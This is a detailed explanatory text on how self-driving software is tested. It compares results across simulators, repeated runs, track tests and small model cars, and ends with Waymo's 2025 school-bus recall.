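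Developers can test how far this knowledge carries over by using rare events that their cars have recorded with both cameras and lidar. They would train the world model without those recordings, then give it only the camera video and have it generate the lidar data. Running the car's detector on the generated and the real lidar data would show whether it makes the same mistakes on both. Costume parades and loose horses would be good first cases, because they are rare enough to test the model but a large fleet has probably recorded a few.

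## When two simulated tests of the same system disagree

Testers can learn a good deal about a simulator's reliability without a real car by running the same scenarios in a second simulator, repeating them in the first, or comparing open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same network. If the software passes a scenario in one simulator and fails it in another, at least one result is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

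### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, Siemens's PreScan and Pro-SiVIC from ESI Group, which employed one of the researchers. The team tested PeVi, a camera-based system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. The scene was a straight street with no buildings and a pedestrian crossing from the right. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed. The team ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator, and each search produced 10 scenarios.

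In all 800 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian came within a metre or half a second of colliding. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the 400 PreScan scenarios and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC ones. Judging by these totals, the simulators seem to agree. But the team then ran each set in the other simulator, with these results:

| | PreScan scenarios rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios rerun in PreScan |
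|---|---|---|
| **Missed at first** | **229** | **236** |
| Missed again | 78 | 212 |
| Detected | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a close encounter | 106 | 24 |
| **Detected at first** | **171** | **164** |
| Missed | 38 | 0 |
| Detected again | 114 | 64 |
| No longer a close encounter | 19 | 100 |

Agreement between the simulators depended heavily on which one had supplied the scenarios. Only 34% of the dangerous misses from PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those from Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Differences in how the simulators move cars and people cannot fully explain this, because about the same number of close encounters disappeared in each direction of transfer (125 and 124). PeVi's detections also changed in 83 of the PreScan scenarios but in none of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

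Borg and colleagues could not tell which of the possible causes explained the disagreement. They had matched the scenes as closely as they could, but the PreScan pedestrian was a man and the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian was a woman in different clothes who moved her arms differently. About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages to PeVi also got lost, so the team ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most common result.

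The two simulators would also have led engineers to look for different faults. In PreScan, most misses happened when the car was going faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they mostly depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. The PreScan searches produced no scenarios with a car slower than 36 km/h (22 mph), so a team that relied on them would have had no scenarios near 17 mph, the speed at which the Waymo car approached the child in Santa Monica.

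### Searching in several simulators at once

One response is to give more weight to failures that occur in more than one simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call a pair of general-purpose simulators used this way "digital siblings". They search for difficult roads in each simulator, run those roads in the other, and combine the results, giving priority to failures that occur in both. They then check how well the combined results predict failures on a digital twin, here a simulated copy of a particular vehicle.

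The pair of simulators predicted the digital twin's failures better than either simulator alone. Stocco's lecture slides give scores for how well the results matched. For a lane-keeping network called Dave-2, the single simulators scored 0.46 and 0.50, and the pair scored 0.66. For another network, Chauffeur, the scores were 0.74, 0.79 and 0.94. However, the twin is also a simulation, so the study does not show how well the pair predicts a real car's failures.

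Searching for failures in each simulator separately wastes time on roads that cause failures in only one. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) therefore test every road in two simulators during the search. Their genetic algorithm, MultiSim, favours roads on which the car drives badly, and about equally badly, in both. They tested three lane-keeping systems using pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in BeamNG or Donkey.

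Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches. Results depended on which two simulators were paired. Stocco's slides show 99% for MultiSim and 90% for digital siblings with BeamNG and Donkey, but digital siblings were more efficient with BeamNG and Udacity.

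Running every scenario in two simulators takes a long time, particularly if one is slow. *SimFusion* (2026) concerns tests that mix simple and detailed simulators. As Stocco outlines the method, a program learns from paired runs to predict when the two simulators will give the same result. The tester then uses only the simple simulator when the program predicts agreement with enough confidence. This saves time, but an unusual scenario in which only the detailed simulator would show the failure may also be missing from the paired runs.

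### Shared faults

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect. How much agreement proves depends on whether the simulators make their mistakes independently. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 dart-outs, the simulator caught 60 of 100 real failures and gave 40 false alarms. Suppose a second simulator is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes:

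| | Real failures | Real passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulators show a failure | 36 | 2 |
| Only one shows a failure | 48 | 76 |
| Both show a pass | 16 | 822 |

About 95% of the failures that occur in both simulators are now real, compared with 60% when only one simulator is used. Only 1.9% of the tests that pass in both simulators miss a real failure, compared with 4.4% with one.

But simulators often make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 real failures involve a child wearing reflective strips, and neither simulator reproduces how the strips flare in headlights. Both miss all 20. If their errors on the other 80 are independent and each catches 60 of those, both miss another 5, so 25 real failures pass in both simulators. Adding more simulators with the same fault can reduce this number to 20 but no further.

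The table also shows a drawback of favouring agreement. Of the 84 real failures that appear in at least one simulator, 48 appear in only one. A search that gives low priority to failures seen in only one simulator may spare engineers 76 false alarms, but it also neglects more than half of the real failures the simulators can reveal. This trade-off is reasonable for engineers who want a short list of faults to fix. But when the decision is whether a car is safe to release, a failure in either simulator is a reason to investigate, perhaps with a track test.

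### Different results from identical runs

The same software can also pass a scenario on one run and fail it on another in the same simulator. Software engineers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in five set-ups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for the slowest, and ran each test ten times. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed at least once and failed at least once.

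| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in controller | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, built-in controller, empty road | 0.9 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

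*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA but none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. A simulator that always gives the same result is easier to work with, but that result can still be wrong.

#### Possible causes

Amini and colleagues fixed the random settings they could control and made the simulators wait for the driving software at each step. They also found no randomness in the outputs of the Pylot and Transfuser networks, so the remaining variation probably comes from the simulator or its connection to the driving software. For example, a small timing difference can change which image the network receives, and both simulators add random noise to every image. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky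 Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time as possible sources. These findings don't establish what caused the flakiness in a particular test.

Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared and left the car with no ground under it. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by turning in circles. The rest looked like ordinary driving with slightly different timing. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly avoided it in others.

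Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot was less flaky than Transfuser because Pylot's separate controller can correct small errors in the networks' outputs. This is plausible, but they tested only one system of each kind. They also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but they used each simulator's own built-in controller, so the difference might come from the controllers.

#### The cost of detecting flaky tests

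A single run can miss a flaky failure. If a car hits a child in 20% of runs of the same dart-out test, one run has an 80% chance of passing. Ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one collision. With Pylot, running each test ten times revealed 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each test once revealed 19.

The same comparison for CARLA's built-in controller is harder to interpret because its figures, unlike Pylot's, seem to conflict. Running each test ten times found 645 failures to keep a distance from vehicles, but only 66 of 1,000 tests were flaky by this measure. Most of the 645 should therefore have failed every time, yet the search that ran each test only once found no such failures.

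Repeating tests takes a lot of computing time. Each Pylot run took 5.6 minutes on average, so running 1,000 tests once would take about four days on one machine, and running them ten times about 39 days. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from one run whether a test is flaky, meaning that its danger score would vary noticeably if the test were repeated. For Pylot, 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky, but it missed 24% of the flaky tests.

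They then used this classifier, along with a second one that looks at several runs, to decide when to repeat a test. This reduced the number of Pylot simulations from 10,000 to 3,631, but the failures the search found were less extreme than those it found with all ten repeats. Training the classifiers had also required the full set of repeated runs. Amini and colleagues expect each combination of simulator and driving software to need its own classifiers, so a developer may have to train new ones after a major software update.

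Some researchers discard tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports removing 1% to 5% of test cases for this reason. This makes a dataset cleaner, but it can remove borderline situations in which a few milliseconds determine whether the car hits someone. Such situations matter because timing and sensor noise vary on real roads too. A developer can instead keep the test and report that the car hit a simulated child in two of ten runs, though that 20% should not be taken as the real collision rate.

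### Small steering errors in open and closed loop

Open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same network can also disagree. Amini and colleagues cite two studies by Haq and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, as evidence that closed-loop simulation can reveal failures that testing a network by itself would miss.

Stocco's slides illustrate open-loop testing with two steering values, 0.23 and 0.25, which differ by 0.02. Suppose that a value of 1 turns the front wheels by 25 degrees, so that 0.02 is half a degree, and that the open-loop test allows an average error of up to 0.05. The network passes easily. Now let it drive on a straight road and always steer 0.02 too far to the left. For small angles, the sideways drift is approximately:

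y = s²e / 2L

Here s is the distance travelled, e is the steering error in radians and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If L is 2.7 metres and e is 0.0087, the car crosses the line after 23 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds at 34 mph.

A network usually steers back when the camera shows that the car is off-centre. If a network with a constant steering error of half a degree to the left steers back by 1 degree for every metre off-centre, the car can settle half a metre to the left, where the correction cancels the error. If it steers back by only half a degree per metre, the balance point is a full metre to the left and the car leaves its lane. These two networks get the same open-loop score if the human driver in the recording stayed in the middle, because the recording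 contains no off-centre views.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose another network steers 0.04 too far left in one image and 0.04 too far right in the next, at ten images a second. Its average open-loop error is twice as large, but after 23 metres the car has drifted only about 11 centimetres, even without correction. A developer who chose the network with the lower open-loop error would therefore choose the one that drives off the road.

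### Image translation and the two kinds of test

In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (2024), Amini and Nejati examined whether open-loop errors predict closed-loop driving better when a translator makes simulated images resemble the network's training images. They tested four lane-keeping networks in BeamNG on 100 random roads, without traffic or pedestrians, at 30 km/h. They drove each road without translation and with each of three translators, including their own, SAEVAE.

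The open-loop score measures how much the network's steering on each image differs from that of a handwritten controller. The closed-loop score measures the car's position in the lane and how often at least half of the car leaves it. The table shows the results for SAEVAE. The last column gives the change in the correlation between steering error and lane departures. A positive number means that translation made the open-loop score a better guide to lane departures.

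| Network | Average lane departures, no translation | Average lane departures, SAEVAE | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | +0.87 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | +1.32 |
| Dave-2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | −0.10 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | +0.29 |

Correlations run from −1 to 1, so an increase of 1.32 is possible only if Chauffeur's correlation without translation was −0.32 or lower. On the untranslated images, larger steering errors therefore went with fewer lane departures, which made the open-loop score misleading.

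Amini and Nejati conclude that SAEVAE improved the correlation for all four networks on at least one closed-loop measure. For Dave-2, the evidence is an increase of 0.01 to 0.03 in the correlation with the car's position in the lane. For Epoch, the same correlation fell by 0.03 or 0.34, depending on how they calculated it. The results also depended on the translator. CycleGAN, an older method, raised Dave-2's correlation with lane departures by 0.42 but lowered Chauffeur's by 0.21.

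The paper reports only the changes in correlation, not the correlations themselves. An increase of 0.87 could take a correlation from 0 to 0.87, which would make open-loop tests very useful, or from −0.87 to 0, which would leave them with no predictive value.

The lane-keeping experiment also used no real images. The four networks were trained on images from the Udacity simulator, which Amini and Nejati used as a stand-in for real ones, so SAEVAE made one simulator's output look more like another's. The drop in lane departures shows that the networks drove better on more familiar images, but not that the failures on untranslated images were false alarms. A real road might also present unfamiliar images, in which case translation would hide a real weakness.

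Developers can check how useful open-loop scores are for their own software by running several versions of a network through both kinds of test. If the versions with the lowest steering errors also leave the lane least often, developers can use open-loop scores to help choose which versions to run through the slower closed-loop tests. They would need to repeat the comparison for braking, since results from empty roads give little information about how well a network responds to a child.

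## The same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle

When two simulators disagree, a run with a physical vehicle can show which one was right. Researchers simulate a scenario, stage it with a real car and compare the test results. Physical runs also vary, so a mismatch can come from how the scenario was staged as well as from the simulator.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison for a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running an early version of Apollo, which uses neural networks to detect obstacles in lidar data. The team came from the University of California, the motoring club AAA, and LG, which made the simulator. They tested the car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, after recording the streets there with lidar and cameras and building a 3D copy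 for the simulator.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping and how long she stood still. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian at that distance in front of the car is almost touching it. The sides are only 0.95 metres from the centre, so some runs counted as unsafe were not close calls.

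The car was unsafe in 2% of 1,294 simulated cases. The team repeated seven cases on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Tests that failed in simulation therefore also failed in 62.5% of runs with the physical car, and tests that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3%. In one unsafe run, the car braked, then inched forward and hit the dummy, which was standing still.

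With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs for such failures could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. But the simulation clearly helped the team choose what to test. Setting up the scene took about eight people half a day, and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes. If the real car were unsafe in 2% of all cases, like the simulated one, a crew that picked cases at random would need about 50 runs, or ten hours, to see one unsafe run, while repeating the simulated failures produced five in eight runs.

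Despite the 93.3%, the simulation could miss most of the cases that are unsafe on the track, because it produced far more passes than failures. About 26 of the 1,294 cases were unsafe in simulation, and at a rate of 62.5%, 16 of them would be unsafe on the track. If only 2% of the other 1,268 cases were unsafe on the track, that would be 25 cases, more than the 16 among the simulated failures. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a rate of either 2% or 20%. The team also chose the passes by hand, so the 15 runs do not represent all simulated passes.

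### Causes of the mismatches

The track results varied widely even when the team repeated the same case. In one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. Some of this variation probably arose because the platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended. If that person was half a second late, the dummy was half a metre behind its planned position.

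Fremont and colleagues list several other possible causes:

- The car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- The simulator may have modelled the car's motion imperfectly.
- The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated camera images were artificial.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which can change its timing.

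To remove the effect of starting the dummy by hand, the team took the dummy's timing from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 at the worst point, on a measure that combines errors in position (metres) and time (seconds). Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4 on this measure. The simulator gives the same output for the same input, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

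The team then replayed the track recordings to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead of her. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. The collision was a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. These are the team's best explanations, which they did not test by changing the software.

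The one case of false confidence, in which the simulated car stayed 5.9 metres away and the real one came within 1.9 metres, was among the planning failures. A planner that keeps switching can produce this kind of mismatch without any fault in the simulated sensor data, because a small change in timing can decide whether the car is waiting or moving when the pedestrian is in front of it. Better images would not fix this, but repeating the simulation with slightly different timings might have revealed it.

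### Later work with full-size vehicles

Some later studies have examined vehicle motion and timing separately. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares closed-loop simulation with recordings of a driverless race car at Monza in June 2023. The driving software had the same settings in the simulation as in the race, which makes it easier to trace differences to the simulator. The slopes and banking at Monza are small, but including them brought the simulation closer to the recordings. This makes the uphill slope a more believable explanation for the sharp turns at GoMentum. The study concerns motion control and does not examine the perception gap.

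*From Code to Road* (2026) describes a vehicle-in-the-loop method that adds real parts in three steps. The driving software first runs on the same computer as the simulated environment, then on a separate one, and finally on the central computer of a car on a test bench. The last step includes the delays of the car's internal network and actuators. If the software passes the first two steps but fails on the test bench with the same simulated sensor data, engineers can look for the cause in those delays or in the car's motion.

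Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) note in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* that full-size vehicle-in-the-loop tests need a lot of space and money. Like many university groups, they use small model cars instead. These cars have real sensors, motors and wheels, and they can crash without hurting anyone. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their survey of the field that small-scale physical tests do not by themselves show what a full-size vehicle would do.

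### One small car in four settings

In their 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a small car with a camera and a lidar-based depth sensor around indoor tracks. They compared real driving with software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests of the same courses, where all obstacles were stationary. The first two courses used a 4-by-4-metre loop in a robotics laboratory. The easier one had two clearly visible obstacles on straight sections. The harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a larger room with a cluttered background, a different floor and thinner lane markings.

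The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that steered from camera images. It learned from 50 laps the team recorded in the laboratory, so its training data contained no simulated images. The modular system used a fixed rule to group nearby lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Its perception did not use machine learning.

A run counted as a failure if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle. The table shows the number of failures in each setting.

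| Course and system | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier course, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easier course, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
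| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the easier course, all four settings gave the same result, so testing only there would have revealed no reality gap in the verdicts. On the harder course, the wholly simulated test gave false alarms for the end-to-end system and false confidence for the modular one. In the unfamiliar room, it gave false confidence for the end-to-end system. The same simulator therefore underestimated the end-to-end system in one room and overestimated it in another, so engineers could not correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

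There were few runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger differences. If the end-to-end system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality on the harder course, the chance that all five failures in its ten runs would occur in simulation would be 1 in 252. The same calculation gives about 1 in 26 for the modular system and 1 in 20 for the unfamiliar room. The exact rates are much less certain, because five real runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

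#### Why the simulated verdicts were wrong

The end-to-end system's false alarms probably came from the simulated camera images. The network had been trained only on real images, and the simulated laboratory did not closely resemble the real one. Simulated views of obstacles scored only 0.21 against the real views on SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1.

This does not explain why the network passed in the simulated version of the second room, where the images were also artificial. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulation left out visual changes that disrupted the network in the real room. The course, which had two semicircular bends joined by straights, may also have mattered. The room and the course changed together, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

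The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. The real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed this error because it used the real car. But the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the harder course, so realistic motion did not make up for unfamiliar images.

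To test the cause of the modular system's failures, the team bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs on the harder course, both in simulation and in reality. The planner, controller and car were unchanged, so the four earlier failures on the physical car must have depended on perception's output. These failures had not appeared in simulation because its depth data were too clean. With the true positions, the largest gap between the simulated and real paths also shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

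This kind of test, in which researchers replace or remove one part to see what changes, is called an ablation. It is harder to do with an end-to-end system, which has no separate list of obstacles to correct. The result also needs careful interpretation, because the true positions were available before the sensor could have detected an obstacle around a bend. Lambertenghi and colleagues say obstacles appearing late caused the failures, but a more cautious planner might have coped with the same late detections by slowing before the bend.

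### Evidence for mixed-reality testing

Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing on every course. For the modular system on the harder course, it also produced the same types of failure, two collisions and two lane departures. The collisions happened in the same place as in the real-world tests, but the departures happened in slightly different places. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the car hit a different obstacle.

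Matching counts from so few runs are weak evidence that the real and mixed-reality failure rates are similar. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with true failure rates from about 16% to 84%, so the two rates could still be far apart. The team also did not fix the number of real runs on the laboratory courses in advance. They did at least five and continued until four had succeeded, then did the same number in the other settings.

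The good match is also less surprising because little of the input was artificial. The camera recorded the real floor, lane markings and background, and the software added only the obstacles, so most of what the end-to-end network needed for steering was real. The modular system only needed the obstacles to be at the right distance, because its fixed rule did not depend on what they looked like.

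In a test with a virtual child, however, the detector has to recognise the artificial part of the image. The experiment does not show that a pedestrian detector would respond to a rendered child as it does to a real one, so a test that places a rendered child in a real street can still create false confidence.

The virtual obstacle also has to be in the right place. At 40 centimetres, the outlines of a single real obstacle and its virtual copy overlapped with a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. With two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres, the score fell to 0.29. The team used cameras around the room to track the car to within about a millimetre, but a full-size test track would need something like precise GPS instead. Delays also matter more at higher speeds. If the virtual image lags by 50 milliseconds, a car approaching at 30 mph receives an image of the child 67 centimetres further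 away than she should be.

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree. The driving software ran on a workstation in every setting, including the physical tests. This made the comparison fairer but excluded any problems that a slower onboard computer might have caused.

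### An earlier study with separate networks

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had already compared many more tests on a similar car, one-sixteenth of full size. The car only had to stay on the road as it drove around an 11-metre indoor track with no obstacles. They trained one copy of each of three kinds of lane-keeping network on simulated images and another on real ones, then tested each copy in the matching setting.

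In ordinary conditions, all the networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The steering commands had about the same distribution in both settings, but the real car's path was less smooth, and its position on the road differed from the simulated car's. Comparing only the steering commands would not have shown these differences. The team suggests noisier images and delays in the steering mechanism as possible causes.

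The team then made driving harder by altering the camera images as the car drove. They added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions at five strengths. In separate tests, they added adversarial patterns calculated to push a network's steering to one side. They scored each lap from 0, for staying on the road, to 15, for leaving the road for good in the first of five sections. The table shows how often the scores matched.

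| Change to the images | Same score | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (285 pairs) | 165 | 44 | 76 |
| Adversarial patterns (36 pairs) | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Overall, the scores matched in 58% of pairs. This measure is strict, because two cars that left the road in different sections usually counted as a mismatch. If we count only whether the car stayed on the road throughout, the paper's figures imply agreement in about 85% of the corruption tests. But the tests were hard, and the real car failed most of them. Of the 86 tests the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25, a much higher share than in the pedestrian tests at GoMentum.

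Changes in brightness and contrast caused some of the largest differences. The networks passed 18 of 45 such tests in simulation and 7 of 45 on the real car. Real light already varied during a lap, while the simulated light stayed the same, so further changes may have been harder to handle on the real car. The adversarial patterns, by contrast, were less effective on the real car, perhaps because natural variation in the images disrupted them.

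Stocco and colleagues conclude from this that developers can test adversarial attacks reliably in simulation alone, but the evidence is too narrow to support that. It covers one method of attack on three kinds of network, and 16 of the 36 simulated results were worse than the real ones. The patterns were also added digitally to the image, whereas a sticker on a real road sign would look different as the light and viewing angle changed.

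Using separate networks makes the simulator look better than it would in ordinary development. Each network drove on the kind of images it was trained on, so the simulator was never tested with a network unfamiliar with its images. A developer normally wants to run the real car's network in the simulator, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. In the earlier study, a mismatch between simulated and physical results could also come from differences between the two networks, even if the simulator was accurate.

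### Steering predictions after image translation

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) reports a closer match between simulation and reality. It repeats and extends the 2020 study by Haq and colleagues, which compared open-loop and closed-loop testing of lane-keeping networks. That study paired real and simulated drives in which a network predicted similar steering, even if the images looked quite different.

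The new study instead used a translator to make real images look simulated. The team recorded 31 drives on their small track, translated all of the nearly 8,000 images, and compared the networks' steering errors on the real and translated versions in open loop. For the networks trained on real images, the differences in error were negligible in 55% of drives for Autumn and 77% for Chauffeur. When the team repeated the original method of pairing drives, the differences were large in 30 of 31 drives for Autumn.

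Steering errors on the real and translated images matched less closely in individual drives than on average. Autumn's average error differed by 0.06, or about 1.5 degrees, but the difference was below 2.5 degrees in only 39% of its drives, compared with 90% for Chauffeur.

These results are more favourable than those of the four-setting experiment mainly because the test was easier. Each translated image began as a real one, so the track, the car's position and the camera angle were already right. The translator, which had been trained on images of the same track, had to change only the appearance. The test included no obstacles, and because it was open-loop, small steering errors could not add up. The comparison therefore shows that a network can give similar steering commands for two versions of a scene, but not that a simulated car and a real one would both stay on the road.

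Stocco and colleagues also attribute their results to their close digital copy of the car and their use of the same set-up in simulation and reality. This explanation is plausible, but such a close match would be harder to achieve for a city full of moving people.

The 2023 study also found that open-loop errors could reveal closed-loop failures. For the three seconds before a car left the road, the team compared its steering with the human driver's steering in the most similar training image. They counted a large error as an open-loop failure and checked normal laps for false alarms. The open-loop and closed-loop results agreed in 94% and 100% of cases for the two simulated networks and in more than 80% for the physical car. When the team instead averaged the error over whole drives, as Haq and colleagues had done, they missed around half of the simulated failures.

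This is useful for diagnosing a failure, because it shows that large errors often occur just before the car leaves the road. It is less useful for predicting a failure, because the team could pick out the right three seconds only after the car had failed in a closed-loop test. Large open-loop errors could also be harmless. In one case, the network began to turn left a few images before the human driver had, which counted as an error although the car drove safely.

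### Choosing which simulated passes to repeat

A common plan is to find failures in simulation and repeat them with a physical car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests this way. This works well for removing false alarms, but it does not find failures that the simulation missed. The modular system had no simulated failures on the harder course, so engineers would have had nothing to repeat and would have missed the perception fault that made the real car fail half its runs.

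Some simulated passes therefore need to be repeated physically, but there are usually too many to repeat them all. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated passes would fail on a physical vehicle takes 3,000 physical repeats. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs a day, after half a day of preparation, those repeats would take about 120 days.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues tried to pick out the most doubtful simulated passes by measuring the network's uncertainty. During each simulated lap, they ran the network 64 times on every image, randomly switching off different parts each time, and measured uncertainty by how much the steering command varied. They then selected the passes with above-median uncertainty for physical testing.

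This meant running 42 of the 86 tests on the real car, and those 42 included 21 of the 25 real failures. A random selection of the same size would have found about 12. The method missed four tests in which the car left the road and could not recover, which is 19% of the 21 tests that ended this way. Stocco and colleagues describe this as a loss of just 5%, calculated as a share of all 86 tests.

These experiments did not test the method with pedestrians, and a network can be wrong without being uncertain. For example, a detector might confidently classify a crouching child as a bag of rubbish, and the simulated pass would get a low priority. If a team also repeats a random sample of the low-uncertainty passes, it can estimate how many such failures its selection misses.

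## What driving on public roads has revealed

Some faults go undetected in every simulated and physical test a developer runs and appear only once the cars are in service. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is a well-documented recent example. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off.

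### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It cited only this incident, which it knew from a media report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had probably been others.

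The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools counted six incidents between May and November 11 in which Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 after the school year began in August. In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

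The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop driving at those hours.

### Why the cars drove on

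Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls a product, explains the fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to make room.

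In these cases the car had noticed the bus and was stopping or had stopped, so poor perception was probably not the main problem. The fault came from the interaction between a new prediction method and an old priority rule. Engineers could have tested each separately and found nothing wrong. This shows why software updates are difficult, since changing the prediction method led the unchanged priority rule to give the wrong command.

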